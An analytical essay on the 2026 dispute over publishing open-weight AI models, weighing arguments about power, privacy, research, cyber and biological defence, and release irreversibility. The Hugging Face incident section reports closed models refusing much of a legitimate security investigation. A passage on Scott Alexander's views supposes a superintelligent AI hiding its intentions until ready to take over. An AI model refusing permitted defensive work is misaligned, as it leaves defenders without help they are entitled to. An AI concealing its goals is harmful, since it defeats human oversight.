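Accounts of the letter give different numbers of signatories because companies kept joining. Nvidia's first version lists 25. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* gives 77 for around 27 July, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives 235 for 2 August. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) page gives more than 270 for 3 August. Hindustan Times' undated editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* gives "nearly 150", a figure that probably dates from between 27 July and 2 August.

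Google and OpenAI signed a little late. Anthropic was the only leading American AI laboratory that declined, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

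His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has. Whether it publishes the weights makes no difference to that danger. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He considers open models potentially riskier here, since it is hard to add safeguards to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. He proposes three measures:

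- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
- stopping large-scale distillation of American models
- requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Under the third measure, how strictly the government treats a model would depend on the model's abilities. Amodei welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He also thinks tests should determine whether open models are more dangerous.

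Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails a mandatory test. The developer of a closed model could add filters or restrict access and try again, but the developer of an open model may have no equivalent remedy, so the test could effectively ban the most capable open models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that Amodei praises open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

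The tests would also have to be global to work. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it is in China's own interest.

### Commercial interests on both sides

Nearly every company in this debate stands to gain from the position it takes. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) and the Hindustan Times editorial describe most of the interests below.

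| Company | Position on the letter | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed | Sells chips to everyone who runs open models, while its largest customers are developing chips of their own |
| Meta | Signed | Its open models undercut closed rivals without hurting its advertising business |
| Replit, a coding platform | Signed | Builds products on other companies' models and wants them to be cheap |
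| OpenAI | Signed late | Sells access to closed models, but may not want the government to decide which models a company can offer |
| Hugging Face | Signed | Has built its business around open models |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Sells access to closed models, was valued at $965 billion in May 2026 and was preparing to sell shares to the public |

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture". He means that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The Hindustan Times editorial adds that all three of Amodei's measures favour companies that already have a lot of computing power. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American companies from competition but denies that this was ever his goal.

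A lot of money depends on the outcome. Open models do about a third of the world's AI work but earn about 4 per cent of the revenue, according to Mozilla figures cited by its technology chief (Krikorian, 2026, *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*). But business interests do not fully predict companies' positions. OpenAI and Google both signed, although they depend on closed models as much as Anthropic does.

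### Spreading power over AI

The argument from power has three premises:

1. Whoever controls advanced AI will have great economic and political power.
2. If the strong models are all closed, a few companies have that control.
3. Published weights let other people use and adapt a model without those companies' permission.

Publishing weights spreads power more widely. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, considers this the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

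The second premise has some support. Three providers account for about 88 per cent of American companies' use of AI through paid interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, which signed the letter. New competitors also face high costs, since training a new version of a frontier model takes billions of dollars, and universities can hardly get the computing power they would need (Konwinski, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, 2026).

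The third premise is weaker than it looks, because someone with the weights can use a model but still lacks the data, staff and computing power to build the next one. Widder, Whittaker and West found in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that companies often use "open" more as marketing than as a technical description. A later paper, excerpted in The Living Library's *Why open AI systems are actually closed and why this matters*, concludes that openness alone does not change the concentration of power in AI.

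Publishing weights therefore spreads power over the use of AI much more than power over its development. Spreading that power still matters because it stops a company from deciding alone who may use a model or what they may ask. For flagship models, though, the main beneficiaries are organisations with servers.

Seger doesn't think the argument justifies releasing every model. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued that some highly capable models should not be released, "at least not initially".

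### Privacy and independence from a supplier

People who need confidentiality or independence from a supplier have good reason to run a model themselves, which they can do only if somebody publishes the weights. Local models also keep working when a cloud service or its network connection fails, as Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* points out.

Access to closed models can be interrupted. In June 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, and customers who relied on them had to wait or switch. Governments have the same concern. Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma for its national language model so that it would own the adapted version, according to a Ukrainian contribution to a report by the Tony Blair Institute.

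Critics reply that users may just be exchanging one supplier for another. The Centre for Future Generations warns in *Towards European open digital ecosystems* that uncritical use of Chinese open models "simply substitutes one dependency for another". Europe has 5 to 6 per cent of the world's AI computing, compared with about 75 per cent in the United States, so it would struggle to replace those models with its own.

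Depending on an open-weight developer is a milder problem than depending on a hosted service. Customers of a hosted service lose the model at once if it shuts down, but if Alibaba stops publishing weights, as it did with Qwen4-Max, users keep the models they have and miss only the next version. A clinic that uses a model to remove names from letters could keep the same one for years, while a software company might need a better one within months to keep up with competitors.

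### Studying models from outside

Researchers can answer some safety questions only by changing a model's weights or examining its internal calculations, and companies rarely let outsiders do either with closed models. Publishing the weights therefore makes more safety research possible. The signatories of the July letter also expect many independent testers to make models safer, as they have made open-source software safer. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, likewise defend open-source technology as safe and secure.

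Outside research has already been useful. Lean users, for example, exposed DeepSeek-Prover-V2's false proofs after one of them ran the small version locally.

Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards, and a comparison with open-source software partly supports him. When a programmer finds a flaw in an open-source program, someone can usually correct a few lines of code and send users the fix. A researcher who finds that a model helps with a dangerous task cannot identify which weights to change, and anyone who wants the dangerous version can keep it.

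Much of this research, including the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, also doesn't need the newest flagship models. Research is therefore a stronger reason to release small models that take little compute to modify than to release flagships. However, some behaviour appears only in the strongest models, and researchers can study it only partly without the weights.

### Arming defenders

Supporters argue that releasing open models improves security. They say that attackers already use advanced AI, and that open models give defenders the equal capability they need without restrictions that block security work. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best test of this argument because the company tried closed models first.

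The attackers used a malicious dataset to run code on a Hugging Face machine, stole credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. To find out what happened, the company had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, including real attack commands (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

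Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate an attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". Their filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days. None of the attackers' data or the credentials in it left the company's systems. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission."

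The case shows that a filter meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders during an attack. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. It adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Vetted access to a closed model might have solved part of the problem. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. A company that had already registered might have avoided the refusals, but it would still have had to send attack data and credentials to an outside company.

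The investigation provides little evidence about whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. The attacking agents ran on OpenAI models that the company was testing at the time, so the attack isn't evidence against open weights either. To compare the two effects, researchers would also need to know how often open models help attackers, and those cases are much harder to observe.

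The case also involved a flagship model, GLM-5.2. It has 744 billion weights, according to Forkast, and a small hospital could not easily run it. Hugging Face did not report whether a model that fits on a gaming graphics card could have done the same analysis. Some lessons from the attack don't depend on AI models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating systems that run untrusted code and watching how credentials are used.

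The balance between attack and defence may also differ by field. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending a population would take years even in the best case. Giving defenders the same model would not close that gap, because they would still have to make and distribute vaccines. The argument that open weights help defenders is therefore more convincing for software than for biology.

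### Why a mistake is hard to undo

The main argument against release starts from what the developer gives up:

1. A developer cannot be sure before release that a capable model is safe.
2. After release, it cannot withdraw the weights, force users to keep the safeguards, or see and stop abuse.
3. With a sufficiently capable model, the harm could be very large.

The developer should therefore keep the weights private until it has good evidence that the model is safe. Amodei has held a version of this view since at least 2023, when he told the US Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". Seger and her colleagues also think extreme risks could outweigh the benefits of publishing some future models.

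The argument does not require that a model is probably dangerous. Suppose that publishing a model is worth 10 units to society if it is safe and costs 100 if it is dangerous, and that there is a 5 per cent chance of danger. The expected value of publishing at once is:

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

The value is positive, so publishing looks worthwhile. But suppose the developer could first run a test that always detects the danger, at a cost of 1 unit for the delay, and would keep a dangerous model private. The expected value of testing first is then:

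0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5

Testing first is worth nearly twice as much, because the developer can still publish later but can't take back a release. But this result depends on the numbers. If the chance of danger is only 0.5 per cent, publishing at once is worth 9.45 and testing first 8.95. If the chance is 5 per cent but the test never detects the danger, testing first is worth only 3.5, which is less than publishing at once. Critics of open weights therefore need to show that a release is permanent, that there is a realistic chance of serious harm, and that a test can detect the danger.

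### Whether attackers will have such models anyway

Krikorian gives the clearest reply, pointing out that a company can cut off only its own customers, because that power comes from its contracts and servers. The attackers Amodei fears were never going to be customers. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Mistral are mostly beyond the US government's reach, and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models. On this view, an American company that withholds its weights deprives honest users of them without stopping criminals.

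The reply works well when an equally capable open model is already available. For example, withholding Phi-4-reasoning in April 2025 would have achieved little, since DeepSeek-R1 had been public for three months. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) gives a framework for judging such cases by their marginal risk.

It is much weaker when a release would give the public something new. One more open model can still matter in several situations:

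- It is the first open model with a particular dangerous skill.
- It has the same skill as existing models but runs on much cheaper hardware.
- It is a much better teacher for distillation or a better starting point for fine-tuning.

GLM-5.3, which came close to the restricted Mythos Preview at building exploits, fits the first description fairly well.

If a rival would publish a similar model four months later, withholding the weights would still prevent up to four months of misuse. Whether that delay is worth the lost benefits depends on how much defenders can do in the meantime.

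The claim that release is inevitable can also become self-fulfilling. Suppose three companies can each build a dangerous model, and each publishes its weights only because it expects the others to. All three models become public, although the companies might have held back if they had trusted one another. Few companies can train a flagship model, so agreement among them is at least conceivable. Developers do sometimes hold back. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max private, and Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 before releasing it.

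For small models the inevitability argument is stronger, because many groups can make them and people already have copies.

### Using the lag to prepare

A more optimistic argument is that open models will become dangerous, but closed models will become dangerous first. Alexander estimates that closed models are about six months ahead and expects the gap to last. If the strongest closed models are under control, their developers would have about six months to warn others and prepare before an open model has the same abilities. In most measurements from 2026, the gap is four to seven months.

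For the argument to work, several things have to go right. Testers have to notice the dangerous skill in a closed model soon after it appears, and the company has to tell people who can act. Defenders need access to the model or its findings, as when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations. They also have to finish their work before an open model catches up:

time to spare = lag − time to discover the danger − time to build and install a defence

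If open models lag by six months, and defenders need one month to discover the danger and four to repair the affected software, the defenders have a month to spare. If the lag shrinks to four months, they finish a month late. A small change in the lag can therefore decide whether defenders have enough warning, even though open models remain behind. Neither lag is long enough for a defence that takes years, such as making and distributing a vaccine.

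Governments have not always used the time well. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Political infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

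Open models can lag on average yet already match the best closed models at some skills, and for those skills the lag gives defenders no warning. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

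If closed laboratories delay releases for safety, open models may catch up faster. The delay still helps if the laboratories share their findings with defenders, but if they keep both the model and the findings secret, defenders get no early warning.

### Scott Alexander's case for neutrality

Alexander expects that open weights probably won't be sustainable in the long run, but he doesn't want AI safety advocates to campaign against them now. His reasons are mainly political. He argues that people resist preparing for disasters and then demand strong action after one happens, so advocates should use their limited influence on dangers for which waiting until the first serious incident would be too late.

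He thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI is such a danger because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He doesn't put criminal hacking in the same group. It could cause billions of dollars in damage, but he expects governments to act long before it destroys the internet. Biological attacks worry him more, though he expects AI to make small attacks somewhat worse before it makes very large ones possible, which would give governments time to respond.

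Alexander himself raises the strongest objection, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody might attempt one between the time when AI makes an attack twice as effective and the time when it makes one a thousand times as effective. No small incident would then serve as a warning. He considers this possible but less likely, because AI would probably also make attacks more frequent.

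Another weakness is that a ban after the first incident could stop the next release, but people would still have copies of the model that caused the incident. Alexander's plan therefore works only if society can tolerate that model staying in circulation permanently. It may be able to tolerate a model that helps criminals steal data, but probably not one that makes large biological attacks much easier.

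He also sees value in open weights because they are the only way for people to own an AI instead of using one on a company's terms. He thinks supporters deserve a chance to show that their defences work.

### The Cato Institute's case against restriction

The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, opposes restrictions more firmly. It argues that neither open nor closed models are inherently better, since they suit different tasks. Open models can be cheaper and easier to adapt, and they make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information. The institute also argues that the American AI industry would become less competitive globally if government policy kept the country's companies from developing competitive open models. It concludes that restricting open models is currently a greater danger than the models themselves.

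The institute accepts that concerns about cybersecurity and about Chinese models in some infrastructure are valid, but it wants policymakers to consider them for AI in general. That approach is reasonable for risks that open and closed models share, such as mistakes in the code they write. However, it doesn't address the objection that a developer can correct or withdraw a closed model but not an open one.

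The institute also cites a study from January 2026 that found open models performing at more than 90 per cent of closed models' level. This finding supports the institute's claim that open models are useful, but it also weakens any claim that they are too limited to be dangerous.

### How the arguments change with the model

The same arguments apply very differently to a 14-billion-weight reasoner, a proof specialist and a flagship model. The table gives a judgement for each, based on the models' abilities in late 2026.

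| Argument | Phi-4-reasoning | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Moderate: individuals can run it, but it is far behind the frontier | Weak outside mathematics and software checking | Strong for organisations with servers |
| Privacy and independence | Strong: it runs on a laptop | Moderate: useful for checking private code | Strong for organisations with servers |
| Research | Strong: cheap to run and change | Strong: users found false proofs | Strong for behaviour that only large models show |
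| Defence | Unproven against complex attacks | Moderate: proofs can make important software safer | Strong for software, weak for biology |
| Irreversibility | Low stakes at present | Low stakes: DeepSeek-V3 was already public | High stakes |
| "Attackers will have it anyway" | Convincing: similar models are everywhere | Convincing: its base model was already public | Weak if the model's skill is new |
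| Time to prepare | Longest | Hardly relevant | Shortest |

The case for publishing a small reasoning model or a theorem prover is therefore strong. Both are useful, and neither adds much to what people could already do. A flagship model offers organisations larger benefits, but a mistake in releasing one would also do the most harm.

These judgements will change as small models improve. Amodei's approach of exempting models based on their abilities handles this better than a fixed size limit, as long as someone repeats the tests for each generation.

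Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) add that a developer can publish some parts of a system and keep others private, so openness is not "all or nothing". Publishing a flagship model's training method or test results would help researchers without giving everyone the model.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes:

- whether a model helps defenders more than attackers in a particular field
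- how soon another developer would publish a similar model
- how far open models trail in dangerous skills, as opposed to average ability
- whether publishing weights actually reduces the concentration of power
- whether tests before release can detect the most serious dangers.

Even if everyone accepted the same answers, they would still disagree about whom to trust with control of powerful AI. Seger described the debate to the Carnegie Council as "a high-stakes control question". Some people are more afraid of a few companies or a government having exclusive access, while others are more afraid of criminals having a copy.

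People also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that regulators should allow even strong open models unless the risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure would reduce it. Seger and her colleagues put more of the burden on developers of the most capable models. When the evidence is thin, as it is for biological attacks, where the burden falls can be enough to decide whether a model should be released.

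The two sides also weigh gains and losses differently. The benefits of open weights are frequent and mostly modest, such as a cheaper service or a private document summary. The worst possible harms are rare and could affect people who never used the model. Someone who gives special weight to avoiding a catastrophe may oppose a release even if its average effect is good, while someone who values personal freedom more may accept a risk that others would not.
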